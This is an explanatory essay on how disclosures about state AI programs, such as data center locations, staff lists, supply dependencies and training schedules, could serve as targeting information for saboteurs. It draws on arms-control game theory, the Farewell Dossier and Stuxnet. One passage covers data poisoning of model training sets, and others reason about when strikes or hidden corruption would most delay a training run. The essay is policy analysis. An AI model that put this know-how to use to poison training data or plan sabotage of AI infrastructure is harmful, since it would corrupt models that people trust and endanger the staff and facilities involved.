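# Disclosures about AI programs as targeting information for saboteurs

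## Why would a state fear that facts about its AI program could help an attacker?

A frontier AI program consists of the data centers, chips, people, data and software that a company or state uses to build its most capable models. Governments that compete in this field, above all those of the United States and China, may ask one another how large their programs are, where the machines are located and what the next model is for. They ask because a government that can check a rival's program has less reason to assume the worst about it. But some of the same facts are targeting information, which helps an attacker choose or find a target, or time or assess an attack.

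### What there is to attack

Most of the money in a frontier program goes into computing power. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, treats this as the main way to make AI stronger and describes developers amassing "compute", meaning specialized chips in very large data centers (CNAS 2025). The chips carry out the training run, the weeks or months of computation that produce a model, and then run the finished model for its users. They stop working without electricity, cooling and network links. The program also has less visible parts, which are the training data, the unpublished methods, and the fairly small number of people who know how to make all of it work together.

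A training run produces a file of numbers, the model's weights, which can be copied like any other file. An attacker who wrecks the building after someone has stored a copy elsewhere destroys expensive machinery but not the model. Timing therefore matters a great deal to a saboteur, so disclosing a schedule of training runs is riskier than it looks.

An enemy may also have reasons to hit a data center that are unconnected with the race to build better models, such as a country's dependence on a few large sites. *Data Center Warfare*, from West Point's Modern War Institute, considers a future in which much of a country's economic activity depends on a few dozen giant campuses, and concludes that defense planners would then have to protect them against sabotage, cyberattack and conventional strikes. Some of that dependence already exists. American Security Project's *Securing U.S. AI Infrastructure*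 (2026) reports that over half of government agencies are adopting agentic AI, meaning systems that make decisions and act without a human operator, and that similar systems handle work in emergency response, transport, banking and health care. Iranian state media gave a military reason for the March 2026 drone strikes on Amazon's Gulf data centers, claiming that one of the sites supported American military operations, according to Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas*.

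Sabotage of an AI program can take several forms, and each calls for different facts.

Cyber sabotage works through the program's own software and data. An intruder might halt a training run, delete files, or quietly corrupt the model so that its owners keep trusting it. One method is data poisoning, which means planting harmful examples in the data a model learns from. Help Net Security's *AI sovereignty makes data centers strategic targets for cyber operations* reports experiments showing that the number of poisoned samples an attacker needs stays nearly constant however large the training set grows. In theory, then, an attacker could poison even a very large training set with little effort. The researchers whose work the article covers left poisoning out of their model of rivalry between states and listed it as future work.

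Physical attacks include missile and drone strikes, entering a facility with a false badge, and cutting a power line. It is harder to deny responsibility for them than for network intrusions, and they are more likely to kill people.

Supply-chain tampering happens before the equipment arrives. An attacker alters a chip, a cooling component or a software update at the factory or in transit, and the victim then installs the faulty part or update. Help Net Security also counts a supplier's refusal to sell as a way to degrade a rival, but the buyer can see a refusal.

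Saboteurs could also attack people through murder, kidnapping, blackmail, or threats that persuade a researcher to leave the field. Names, homes and habits are useful for such attacks. A list of people for inspectors to interview would reveal the names, while an inventory of chips would reveal none of these facts.

### What disclosure is supposed to achieve

A confidence-building measure is a step, such as a data exchange or a visit, that states take to reduce each other's fear of attack or surprise. In the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, for example, thirty-five states agreed to announce military maneuvers of more than 25,000 troops at least three weeks ahead. Armies kept their tanks and continued to exercise, but a neighbor who saw columns moving toward the border could compare them with the notice and conclude that they were part of the announced exercise rather than an invasion. Such a measure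 works by giving the worried state a fact that it can check and that would be different if its fears were true. A promise of good intentions provides no such fact, since a state planning an attack would make the same promise.

Proposals for AI borrow this logic. Jacob Stokes and Daniel Remler of CNAS, whose argument appears in the digest *Sharper* (2026), want Beijing and Washington to agree on steps that prevent accidents with military AI without putting unrealistic limits on innovation. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* goes further and sets out a strategy of mutual restraint, assurance and resilience. It criticizes Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, a proposal under which great powers would deter one another by threatening to sabotage dangerous AI projects. Assurance here means convincing a rival that it will not suffer for holding back, which a state probably could not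 do without showing the rival something about its own program.

### Why a rival might strike before AGI exists

The fear concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive tasks, though definitions vary. A state that expected AGI to give its rival an overwhelming advantage might decide to damage the rival's program first. This is preventive sabotage, which aims to stop a feared future capability before any attack by the rival. Strategists distinguish it from preemption, which answers an attack that seems about to begin. A preventive attacker acts on a forecast, so anything that changes the forecast can change its decision.

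In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) identify four variables that a state's decision to attack preventively would depend on. Their study for RAND, the American policy research institute, later appeared as *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*. It covers the politics of AGI without judging whether the technology will arrive. Clark describes the four variables in *Import AI 430*, a newsletter on AI research.

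Four variables affect whether a state would attack a rival's AI program. The first is the size, speed and durability of the expected shift in the balance of power. Other states have time to catch up with a rival that will be somewhat richer in fifteen years, but not with one that will be militarily unbeatable in eighteen months and stay so. The second is whether an attack would stop the program or only delay it by a few months and leave behind an angrier opponent. The third is the downsides of attacking, including the danger that a limited strike grows into a general war. The fourth is how inevitable conflict seems. A leader who expects the stronger rival to leave the country alone has little reason to attack, however large the shift, while one who expects conquest or endless blackmail may feel that waiting only worsens the odds.

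The pressure for preventive war is greatest when leaders believe that AGI will bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, that the change will come fast, that whoever gets there first will stay ahead, and that force can prevent this without setting off the war they fear. These conditions are demanding, and Burdette and Demelash judge the absolute probability of preventive war to be low. They also find that such a war is more likely to be an attempt to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one. On their analysis, the leading state deserves at least as much attention as the lagging state, which people usually imagine as the attacker.

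That low estimate comes from reasoning through three scenarios, since no state has yet fought a war over AGI. It also covers only war. Covert cyber sabotage costs less and is less likely to escalate, so by the study's own variables it should tempt governments that would never order an air raid. A state may reasonably think war improbable and still worry that saboteurs could use a list of its data centers.

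The pressure to attack also depends heavily on what leaders believe about AI, whether or not they are right. Clark infers that officials who come to see powerful AI as world-changing may become more willing to attack over it. The pressure falls if AI spreads slowly through economies and armies, as most earlier technologies did.

### What Stokes wrote about striking data centers

In late summer 2026 this theoretical discussion reached the press. On August 27 CNAS published a report by Stokes, a national security official under President Obama and now deputy director of the think tank's Indo-Pacific program. Eight days later, Wilkins (2026) reported on the American site Futurism, in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, that Stokes wanted readiness drills, up to and including strikes on Chinese data centers. The Chinese news site Guancha covered the story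 the same day in *“鲁莽至极”，美智库竟提议袭击中国数据中心* (2026) ("Utterly reckless": American think tank actually proposes attacking Chinese data centers). A week later, the technology site TechRadar published Collins (2026), whose headline phrased the idea as a command: *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI*.

The nine recommendations in CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026) are milder, and neither they nor the paper's summary mentions strikes. The closest recommendation is for the United States to hold a scenario exercise to test when and how it might intervene to stop China from developing AGI. Another is to prepare to reverse engineer or steal the technology if China develops it first. A third is to establish diplomatic channels with China on AI, and Stokes notes that prospects for such talks had improved since the two countries' leaders discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026.

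The journalists' quotations from the body of the report suggest that they did not invent the strikes, although the summary alone might give that impression. Wilkins quotes Stokes writing that a "laggard state" could try to sabotage the leader's AGI systems by "physical infiltration or offensive cyber operations", and that cyberattacks "might not provoke large-scale retaliation". The French site Developpez, in *Un ancien responsable de l'administration Obama estime qu'il est temps d'envisager*, also quotes a line in which Stokes calls strikes the most dangerous option and the most likely to end in war. Developpez is not a fully independent source, since its headline translates Wilkins's almost word for word. Still, the line sounds like an analyst comparing options, and it fits the recommendation for an exercise.

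At a public online event a week after publication, Stokes urged the Pentagon, the National Security Agency and other parts of the American government to start working out what they would need to know about a Chinese AGI program before they could justify extreme measures against it. Some of the confusion began with that event, because Wilkins joins a remark Stokes made there, about the need to think through "the particulars of that", to a written passage about bombing, as if Stokes had written both and meant only bombing. Wilkins also presents the report as assuming that AGI is inevitable, but Stokes takes no position on whether it will emerge and only posits a world in which it is imminent or already here. Stokes also doubts part of the case for attacking at all. He argues that AGI would not automatically bring geopolitical dominance, because the state that had it would still have to convert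 it into wealth and power, and might fail.

On the fairest reading, Stokes treats strikes as an option for the government to study, ranks them as the most dangerous option, and does not recommend carrying them out. "Says it's time to consider" is therefore a roughly accurate description of Stokes's position, but "proposes attacking" is wrong.

The stronger version has still spread further. An AI-generated entry in the AI incident monitor kept by the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, refers to the strikes as a "recommendation". The entry is titled *US Think Tank Proposes Military Strikes on Chinese AI Data Centers*. An official in Beijing who had to decide whether to declare a data center to the Americans would probably have met the idea in that form. Even the accurate version gives such an official reason to hesitate, because Stokes wants the United States to develop a technically sophisticated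 way to track the inputs to AGI. A good tracking system would help Washington see that it had nothing to fear, but it would also supply much of the intelligence needed for an intervention. The United States has reason to worry too, since the "laggard state" in Stokes's analysis could be either country.

### One data center, declared

Suppose State A tells State B about a single large data center. A discloses the site's location and the month the next training run will start. It also discloses that the site holds 400,000 advanced chips, a third of all the chips A uses for training. B's inspectors may visit and count the chips.

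B had been afraid because its analysts had guessed from trade figures that A might be gathering a million chips in one place for a sudden leap to AGI. The visit shows that the site is less than half that size. In Burdette and Demelash's terms, the expected shift in power has become smaller and slower, so the case for a preventive attack is weaker and B's leaders can wait.

Now suppose B's leaders have already decided that A must never get AGI and lack only a workable plan. They learn from the same page that one site holds a third of A's training capacity, where that site is, and in which month an interruption would set A back most. The expected shift in power matters less to them because their minds are made up about it, but the information raises the second variable, the chance that an attack would work. A must decide whether to send the declaration without knowing for certain which of these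 governments will read it, and the calm government that receives it this year may have lost power by the time the training run begins.

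## What would a saboteur need to know?

The hostile government in that example knows a location, a share of capacity and a month, but that is not yet enough to do damage. A saboteur has to decide what to attack, find out where it is, work out which part of it matters, choose when to act, and judge afterwards whether the attack worked. A state might disclose four kinds of facts about its AI program: locations, key personnel, supply dependencies (things the program needs and cannot easily make or replace) and training schedules.

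The disclosures only loosely match the decisions an attacker has to make. An attacker who knows a location knows where to go but almost nothing about which part matters. A list of supply dependencies is more useful for that, because it shows what the owner would struggle to replace. A schedule helps the attacker decide when to act. Names are useful for harming or coercing a person, and also for gathering information, since someone inside the program can describe everything else in it. No single declaration reveals whether an attack worked. The attacker would need later information, which an annual data exchange or a return visit by inspectors would provide.

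A saboteur's choice of target depends partly on what the program is short of. *AI Sovereignty* (Clancy and Naugle, 2026), a study from the University of Maryland and Sandia National Laboratories, maps how a country's AI capability depends on chips, electricity, water, data sets and skilled workers. Each input takes a different time to expand, and a shortage of any one stops growth, so a country with plenty of chips may stall because it lacks the electricity to run them. By the same logic, sabotage holds a rival back when it damages a scarce input, because a surplus would absorb the damage to a plentiful one. But the model has no numbers, so nobody could use it to identify the scarce input in a real country. A declaration that listed a program's chips, power and staff together might provide that information.

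Governments also choose targets with far less information than an inspection report would give them. About a month after the drone strikes on Amazon's Gulf data centers, Iran warned that it considered certain American companies military targets in the region. Clancy and Naugle recount that its list included Microsoft, Google and Nvidia alongside Boeing.

### Locations

An owner cannot move a large data center, and building another is slow. Brookings lists permits, environmental reviews, scarce components and a shortage of skilled construction workers as obstacles. It also cites growing opposition from neighbors, which has led some American counties to impose moratoriums on new sites. A disclosed location therefore stays useful to a saboteur for as long as the building stands. After a disclosure, the owner can only add guards, harden the site or spread the work over more sites.

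A criminal group or a lone attacker with a car can use a data center's address as well as an air force can. They probably need it more, since states can find large data centers with satellites. When one government gives another an address in confidence, most of the harm may come from a leak to people outside both governments.

The work done inside a building changes faster than its address. An owner with several sites can move a training run between them, so a statement that a certain site trains the next flagship model may be out of date within months.

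In a shared building, the tenant's name may be more sensitive than the address. Shah and Feldman (2026), in *The Global Data Center Boom Is a Gift to Spies*, describe colocation, in which several companies rent racks of servers in one facility. Colocation facilities make up more than 90 percent of public data centers and hold roughly a fifth of the world's computing capacity. The building may be easy to find, but landlords rarely advertise who rents space in it. Naming the tenant mainly helps someone who could get inside, such as another tenant or a maintenance contractor. Shah and Feldman worry chiefly about spying, but the same access would let someone disrupt the work. A tenant can move more easily than an owner can rebuild, but it may find no space elsewhere because vacancies are near zero for the third year running.

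### Key personnel

Researchers' knowledge goes out of date as methods spread and people change jobs, but their names stay useful for coercion as long as they have something to lose. That may be long after they have stopped being important to the program. An employer can move researchers to other projects, pay for guards or stop printing names on papers, but it cannot change their families or their pasts.

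Threatening people takes little technical skill, so a staff list would be useful to the widest range of attackers, including a state, a gang that kidnaps for ransom, or one person with a grievance. Governments have the killings of Iranian nuclear scientists in mind when they resist handing over such lists.

*America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025) is the most detailed published account of this exposure in AI. Harris and Harris, of the firm Gladstone AI, spent a year on it and interviewed more than a hundred specialists, including laboratory staff and former intelligence officers. They describe Chinese intelligence pressuring researchers abroad through relatives in China, with penalties that start small and rise to confiscation or imprisonment. Most of their sources are anonymous, and they have blacked out many passages. They also want the American government to secure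 frontier AI research much more tightly, so the account is better read as advocacy that draws on well-placed informants than as a survey.

Much of the personnel risk they describe is theft, in which a recruited researcher passes on a method. They report that an insight that cuts the computing power needed by a factor of ten might take ten minutes to explain. The same recruit could help a saboteur by filling in whatever an official declaration left out.

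### Supply dependencies

A disclosed dependency stays useful to a saboteur until the owner can find another supplier. That may take weeks for software, but it takes years for heavy electrical equipment. Harris and Harris found that many critical data center components were on back-order for several years, and they expect that moving production to the United States or its allies would also take years. The owner can therefore change this kind of fact, but only slowly and at great expense.

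*Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, an Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) report that draws on 21 experts, urges Western governments to map which data center components come from China and then buy them elsewhere. The map would help defenders, but it would also be very useful to any saboteur who stole it. China would learn less from it than other rivals would, because Chinese manufacturers already know a good deal about what they sell and to whom. According to Carnegie Mellon University, China dominates much of the technology that the United States is using to expand its power grid. A rival that is also the supplier can act without any disclosure. Harris and Harris expect deliveries of generators and transformers to slow down "mysteriously", with no announced policy.

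The US government has been slow to reduce this dependence. Shah and Feldman report that the Commerce Department drafted a rule restricting Chinese equipment in American data centers, but that the Trump administration shelved it in early 2026. IAPS had also complained that no security standard existed specifically for AI data centers. The American standards agency NIST has since drafted guidance for them and took comments on it until late September 2026. The law firm Wiley describes the draft in *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security*.

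Tampering with goods usually requires control of a factory or shipping route, so supply information is mostly useful to states. A criminal group could use information about software suppliers by breaking into a company whose product the program relies on. A lone attacker can seldom do much with a list of suppliers, though individuals do get into AI companies by other means. IAPS cites a significant 2023 breach at OpenAI, which the company judged to be the work of one person with no link to a foreign government.

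### The Soviet shopping list

During the Cold War, one state used its knowledge of a rival's needs to commit sabotage. In 1970 the KGB, the Soviet security service, set up a directorate to collect Western technology. Vladimir Vetrov, an engineer and KGB colonel who evaluated what its officers collected, gave French intelligence 4,000 documents under the code name Farewell. President Mitterrand told President Reagan about this source in July 1981. The documents showed what the KGB had obtained and what it still wanted.

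Gus Weiss, then on the staff of Reagan's National Security Council, recounts in *The Farewell Dossier* that in January 1982 he proposed to the director of the CIA that the United States supply the items on this shopping list itself, altered to seem genuine on arrival and fail later. By his account, doctored computer chips ended up in Soviet military equipment, flawed turbines were installed on a gas pipeline, and defective plans disrupted chemical plants and a tractor factory.

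To do this, the Americans needed to know which goods Soviet buyers wanted badly enough to steal, and knowing where the Soviet factories stood would not have been enough. Because the goods were stolen, the KGB could hardly ask the maker for help or return a faulty chip. An AI program that buys restricted chips through front companies is in a similar position, so it has good reason not to disclose what it lacks. Harris and Harris describe China importing controlled chips through subsidiaries, many of them created for the purpose.

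Weiss thought the scheme could still work if the Soviets discovered it, because suspicious officials would then reject sound equipment along with the bad. He called the program a great success and wrote that the Soviets never detected it, but the idea had been his. Oleson (2024), in *Farewell Dossier*, reports that Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer who spied for Moscow, revealed that the Americans might be feeding the Soviets false data for their space shuttle.

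The operation's most famous result may never have happened. Thomas Reed, who had also served on the National Security Council staff, wrote in a 2004 memoir that sabotaged control software blew up a Siberian gas pipeline in 1982, in an explosion visible from space. Weiss's account mentions the flawed turbines but no explosion. Vasily Pchelintsev, who headed the KGB office in the region at the time, said in The Moscow Times' *KGB Veteran Denies CIA Caused '82 Blast* that a pipeline did explode that April, but because builders had laid it badly, and that workers rebuilt the damaged sections in a day.

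Pchelintsev had an obvious interest in denying a CIA success. But if that April explosion is the one Reed meant, the dates support the denial. Reed recalled that the software ran normally for four or five months before it failed, and Weiss had proposed the scheme only in January. Oleson tells the story of the explosion as fact in the main text, but concedes in a note that there is little contemporary evidence and quotes the scholar Thomas Rid, who would not count it as a proven case. The National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington, announced in Unredacted's *Agent Farewell and the Siberian Pipeline Explosion* (2013) that it had filed requests for government records. By Oleson's account, the American government has released nothing that confirms the story.

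### Stuxnet and the layout of one plant

Stuxnet, malicious software that most analysts attribute to the United States and Israel, required much more detailed knowledge. Its target was the Iranian uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. The plant's location was already known, because international inspectors had sealed equipment there years earlier.

The Natanz plant relied on thousands of centrifuges, fast-spinning machines that separate one form of uranium from another. Langner (2013), in *To Kill a Centrifuge*, explains that the Iranian model was obsolete and often broke. Engineers had therefore built an unusual protection system that isolated a failing machine and let the others run on. An early version of Stuxnet took over this system to raise the gas pressure and damage the machines. It acted only on industrial controllers whose set-up matched the one its developers expected. Langner describes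 the whole operation as aimed at "one specific, unique target".

Such exact knowledge can quickly lose its value. The Iranians could not move the plant, but they might have made the code useless by rearranging the equipment if they had known there was a reason to. An inspector counting chips at a data center does not need comparable detail about how its cooling or power controls are configured.

How the attackers learned the plant's layout is not public. Official press photographs of a presidential visit in 2008 show the plant's control screens, and Langner remarks that no Western plant manager would have cleared them for publication. But the attackers must have learned the layout some other way, because someone had already uploaded a copy of the early version of the malware to a virus-scanning service in 2007. At most, the photographs could have helped them check or update what they knew.

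The attackers had help in judging whether Stuxnet worked, because inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency reported every quarter on the state of the centrifuges. The Christian Science Monitor gives a peak of 8,692 installed machines in November 2009, and by the following February Iran had disconnected about 1,000 of them. *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?*, from the private Institute for Science and International Security, derives that loss from the inspectors' figures, and whoever built Stuxnet could have done the same. The figures could not establish the cause, though. Langner notes that the problems of 2009 could in theory have been unrelated to Stuxnet, and machines at the plant failed all the time.

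### When a training schedule matters

Suppose a training run lasts 90 days, and the engineers save a copy of the unfinished model every hour and keep copies at another site. An attacker who briefly interrupts the run destroys at most an hour of work. If restarting takes five hours, the delay is at most six hours, which is less than 0.3 percent of the run's 2,160 hours. The delay is the same on day 10 as on day 80, so an attacker gains nothing from knowing how far along the run is.

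Now suppose the attack puts the whole site out of action. Harris and Harris asked the head of security at one data center how long it would take to recover from a strike on a key component, and the answer was "A year? Six months at least." That is one person's estimate for one building, but it can serve as an illustration. If the strike comes on day *t* of the 90-day run, the engineers wait 180 days and then do the remaining 90 − *t* days of work. The run ends on day *t* + 180 + (90 − *t*) = 270, which is 180 days late whatever the value of *t*. On these assumptions, the month of the next training run was the least dangerous item in State A's declaration, because the timing of the strike doesn't change the delay.

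The date matters more if the only saved copies were in the building. The engineers then also lose the work already done, and the delay becomes 180 + *t* days, which is 190 days for a strike on day 10 and 260 for one on day 80. An owner can prevent that extra loss by storing copies elsewhere, which costs little compared with a training run.

The pattern reverses if the owner can immediately continue on other machines at half speed. A strike on day 10 leaves 80 days of work that now take 160, so the model is 80 days late. A strike on day 80 makes it only 10 days late.

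For a government trying to prevent a model from being completed, the most important date is the end of the training run, because destroying the site after that would not destroy a copy stored elsewhere. The government needs only a rough idea of that date. A leader who is ready to act in March gains little from learning that the run ends on May 9 rather than May 20.

Hidden corruption is different because engineers keep saving copies of the spoiled model until somebody notices. If the damage happens on day 10 and they discover it on day 80, they lose 70 days of work plus the time it takes to find the fault. A saboteur would also have to poison the training data before the engineers use it, or tamper with the machines before they are installed. The useful dates for such attacks may therefore fall months before the run, and would appear in purchasing and construction plans rather than in a declaration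 of the starting month.

A training run's schedule loses most of its value to a saboteur when the run ends, and until then the owner can easily change it by starting a week late. It is mainly useful to a state that already has an attack prepared. A criminal group might also use it, since a company that has promised a release and is in the last week of an expensive run may pay a ransom sooner. Companies do not always keep such information private. Harris and Harris write that they were already receiving updates on unpublished training runs in 2020, when they were independent researchers.

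## Why can the same information both reassure and endanger?

Many of the facts that would help a saboteur are ones a worried rival wants to check. The political scientists Coe and Vaynman (2019) model this overlap mathematically in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*. Arming is expensive, so two states could in principle save money by negotiating the outcome that an arms race would give them, but they rarely do. The usual explanation is that each fears the other will cheat in secret. Coe and Vaynman think this is incomplete, because a state can show that it is not cheating by letting its rival inspect it. They think a full explanation must also account for why states refuse such inspections.

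Monitoring good enough to prove compliance may also reveal how to attack the monitored state, a problem known as the transparency–security trade-off. An inspector who visits a base to confirm that it holds no banned weapons also sees its layout, its guards and the condition of everything else there. Whatever a monitor learns beyond the fact it was sent to check is called collateral information.

### The two states and their choices

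In the model, state A monitors and state B may arm. (In the earlier example of the declared data center the letters were the other way round, and A did the disclosing.) The two states share something they both want, such as territory or influence, and they divide it again in every period. Each period runs as follows:

1. A either takes a costly action against B, which ends the game, or offers B a share.
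2. B decides whether to be open or closed to monitoring. It then accepts the offer or rejects it, and a rejection also ends the game in conflict.
3. If B has accepted, it decides whether to try to arm.
4. If the attempt succeeds, everyone knows, and A has to offer B more from then on. If it fails, A may or may not find out that B tried.

The costly action can be an invasion, a limited strike, a covert attempt to overthrow B's government, sanctions or an arms build-up. The model treats these the same because each costs A something and preserves A's power relative to B. Opening up can likewise mean admitting inspectors, allowing overflights or reporting information, so a written list of data centers would count.

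The symbols below simplify the paper's notation, and the numbers belong to an invented example.

| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| δ | Weight both states give to the next period compared with this one | 0.9 |
| T | Total value to be shared over all periods, 1/(1 − δ) | 10 |
| k | Cost to B of one attempt to arm | 0.1 |
| λ | Chance that one attempt succeeds | 0.1 |
| N | B's value once it has armed | 9 |
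| Vᴬ, Vᴮ | What A and B get if they make no deal | 6 and 2 |
| τ | Chance that A detects an attempt, which rises with B's openness | 0 if B is closed |
| a | How much military advantage openness gives A | 2 or 6 |
| Oᴬ, Oᴮ | What A and B get from conflict while B is open | 6 + aτ and 2 − aτ |

In a deal, B promises not to arm and A offers better terms in return. If A catches B cheating, the better terms end. In what Coe and Vaynman call a closed deal, A relies on its own spies and satellites to detect cheating. In an open deal, B also cooperates with the monitoring, and the deal must then meet two conditions.

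The transparency requirement is that B must do better by complying than by arming in secret:

δ(λ + τ(1 − λ))S ≥ δλ(N − Oᴮ) − k

S is the surplus, T − Oᴬ − Oᴮ, which conflict would destroy. The left side is the reward B risks losing, multiplied by the chance that A learns of the attempt, either because it succeeds or because A detects it. The right side is B's expected gain from arming, minus the cost. This version applies when A would punish cheating by attacking while B is still open. If A would rather return to having no deal, Vᴬ and Vᴮ replace Oᴬ and Oᴮ.

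The security requirement limits how much the monitoring can reveal:

1 + δOᴬ − k + δ(λN + (1 − λ)Vᴮ) ≤ T

The 1 is the value of the current period, which the two states have already divided. The term δOᴬ is what A could get by attacking in the next period, with the advantage that openness has given it. The other terms are what B could get by expelling the monitors and arming openly. B can dissuade A from attacking by offering it a large enough share, but the more A has learned, the larger that share must be. The deal fails when that share leaves B with less than it could get by expelling the monitors and arming openly.

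Coe and Vaynman draw three corollaries from their results. Corollary 1 is that the states will make a closed deal if and only if A's own monitoring is good enough relative to B's temptation to cheat. Corollary 2 is that if openness gives A no military advantage, a deal is always possible, however tempting it is for B to arm, and the monitoring never has to be perfect. Corollary 3 is that if A's own monitoring is too weak for a closed deal, the states will make an open deal if and only if the least openness that deters B from cheating is no greater than the most that B can safely allow.

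### The example with numbers

If the two states in the table make no deal, they fight, because A and B need at least 9.74 between them to accept peace and B's attempts to arm leave only 9.47 to share. Conflict gives A 6 and B 2 and destroys the remaining 2. A closed deal can't prevent that loss, because A detects nothing without B's help.

Suppose B opens up halfway, so that τ is 0.5, and a is 2. A could now get 7 from attacking, so the deal must give A at least 7, which leaves up to 3 for B. From the next period on, complying is worth 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 to B. If B arms in secret instead, it loses 0.1 and has a 10% chance of getting 9. If the attempt fails, A has a 50% chance of catching it. B gets 1 from the attack that follows if it is caught and keeps its 3 if it isn't, for an average of 2. Cheating is therefore worth −0.1 + 0.9 × (0.1 × 9 + 0.9 × 2) = 2.33. Closing first and arming openly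 is also worth 2.33, since a failed attempt then leaves B with its no-deal value of 2. Both are worth less than 2.7, so B does best by keeping the deal.

For other levels of openness, the transparency requirement reduces to (1.62 − 0.09a)τ ≥ 0.35. The security requirement reduces to aτ ≤ 1.41, which means an attack must never be worth more than 7.41 to A.

| Advantage to A from openness (a) | Least openness that deters B | Most openness B can allow | Is a deal possible? |
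|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.22 | No limit | Yes |
| 2 | 0.24 | 0.71 | Yes |
| 4 | 0.28 | 0.35 | Yes, within a narrow range |
| 6 | 0.32 | 0.24 | No |

No deal is possible once a passes about 4.8. When a is 6, openness of 0.3 fails both tests. A could get 7.8 by attacking, so B can keep at most 2.2, and complying is worth only 1.98 to B, less than arming in secret (2.01) or closing (2.33). The minimum in the second column rises with a for the same reason, since A must be given more to keep it from attacking, which leaves less to reward B for complying.

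The danger of an inspection depends on what else the inspector would see. Coe and Vaynman compare a ban on producing the material for nuclear bombs with a ban on building it into weapons. The material comes from a few large, slow plants. Weapons work is quick and small, and it could happen at many military bases, so checking for it would mean searching places full of unrelated secrets. Inspections also reveal less in a state where civilian companies own the sites and a free press already reports on them than in one where the army owns the sites and the government censors the news.

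A neutral monitor that reported only whether B was complying would in principle reduce *a* to zero. But B may fear that A's spies will infiltrate the monitoring body, as American intelligence reportedly infiltrated the United Nations inspectors in Iraq.

Corollary 2 relies on Coe and Vaynman's assumption that each period is short enough that a single attempt to arm rarely succeeds before A can respond. If half of B's attempts succeed before A can respond (λ = 0.5), complying is worth at most 3.6 to B and arming is worth 4.85, even when monitoring catches every attempt and leaks nothing. In this example, no monitoring can support a deal once λ passes about 0.3. The assumption is reasonable for battleships, which took years to build, but less so for AI if a program could make a decisive jump between two inspections.

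The basic model lets only B arm, which is a poor description of two competing powers. In the online appendix to *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman solve a version in which both states can arm and both can open up. The main results still hold, but a severe trade-off for either state is enough to prevent a deal.

### Warships, aircraft and armies between the wars

After the First World War, the great powers held conferences on limiting their land, air and naval forces, but succeeded only with warships. The Washington treaty of 1922 and the London treaty of 1930 capped the size, total tonnage and guns of large ships, and held back naval competition until the mid-1930s.

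Corollary 1 fits the naval treaties well. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, and spies and newspapers could follow its progress. The British Admiralty considered inspection "clearly unnecessary" for counting ships or measuring their guns. A navy might have hidden a small excess in tonnage, but not one large enough to matter.

Coe and Vaynman class these treaties as closed deals with no cooperative monitoring, which slightly oversimplifies them. The Washington treaty, as printed in H.M. Stationery Office's *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament* (1924), obliged each power to tell the others promptly when it authorized a replacement ship, laid its keel and completed it, and to report the ship's displacement and main dimensions. Such reports count as cooperation in their model. The 1936 London naval treaty also required an annual exchange of building programs. Governments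 accepted these disclosures about major weapons, very probably because a rival's spies would soon have learned most of the same facts.

Armies and air forces were harder to watch. A country with conscription could expand its army quickly, and a factory that made airliners could switch to bombers. Inspectors could have dealt with this, as Allied teams had shown in Germany after the war. Even the French, who were inclined to be strict with Germany, admitted the system had worked.

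Britain would not accept the same treatment. In 1932 the Admiralty warned the cabinet that some stocks of war material had fallen dangerously low, and that this was tolerable only as long as other countries did not know. American officials worried more specifically that Japanese inspectors would learn too much about the defenses of the Philippines, which Japan could use for targeting.

The British case fits the model less closely than the American one. Britain had promised in the Locarno treaty of 1925 to defend France against a German attack, and ministers feared that inspections would show the French how little Britain could do to keep that promise. The First Lord of the Admiralty spoke of the "bareness of the cupboard". The danger was that a friend would lose confidence, whereas the model describes an enemy learning how to win. Officials who disliked disarmament for other reasons would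 have found secrecy a convenient objection, but they made the argument in cabinet papers that they did not expect foreigners to read, so it was probably not just a pretext.

Coe and Vaynman found little support in the conference transcripts, or in British and American internal papers, for the rival explanation that governments were trying to limit only offensive weapons. The delegates never agreed on which weapons were offensive, and each government tended to describe the ones it relied on as defensive.

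Coe and Vaynman also apply the model to Iraq and the Cold War, and they calculate that the arms races in their three cases account for about 40 percent of the world's military spending over two centuries. This shows that the cases are important, but the figure does not measure how much of that spending the trade-off caused.

### How the technology affects the trade-off

The interwar powers could limit battleships but not bombers, partly because of the characteristics of the weapons themselves. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) develops this observation into a theory of dual-use technology, which has both military and civilian uses. The theory considers how easily an observer can tell the military version of a technology from the civilian one (distinguishability) and how widely armed forces and industry use it (integration).

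Monitors have to look more closely at a technology with low distinguishability, and a close look reveals more if the technology is also highly integrated. Vaynman and Volpe give the example of inspectors who check that a civilian drone factory is not building armed drones. The inspectors would also learn about the wider production base for military drones, which an enemy could bomb in wartime or sabotage in peacetime.

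Vaynman and Volpe tested the theory on 24 weapon technologies. Some of these changed character over time, which gave them 29 cases.

| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to tell apart** | Long-range missiles since 1970: states reached agreements with several kinds of monitoring | Warships, armored vehicles: states relied on their own intelligence or accepted restricted inspections |
| **Hard to tell apart** | Nuclear material: states accepted intrusive inspections | Cyber weapons, drones, satellites since 1970: almost no agreements |

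They call the bottom right of this table the "dead zone". The only agreement they found there is the Biological Weapons Convention, which had serious verification problems from the start.

Nuclear technology is the encouraging case. A plant that makes fuel for power stations can also make material for bombs, so only inspectors can tell which it is making. Governments let them in because a nuclear plant reveals little about the rest of a country's armed forces. West German officials worried in 1967 that the Soviets would use inspectors for industrial espionage. But they also saw that inspections would let Moscow confirm that West Germany was not building a bomb, which would give the Soviets less reason to launch a preventive attack.

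The categories involve judgment, and the two papers, which share an author, seem to conflict on aircraft. In the interwar study, nobody could reliably separate military from civil aviation. *Dual Use Deception* lists aircraft among the technologies whose military and civilian versions are easy to tell apart. Perhaps airliners and bombers had grown less alike by the time of the aircraft agreements it discusses, which all date from after 1950.

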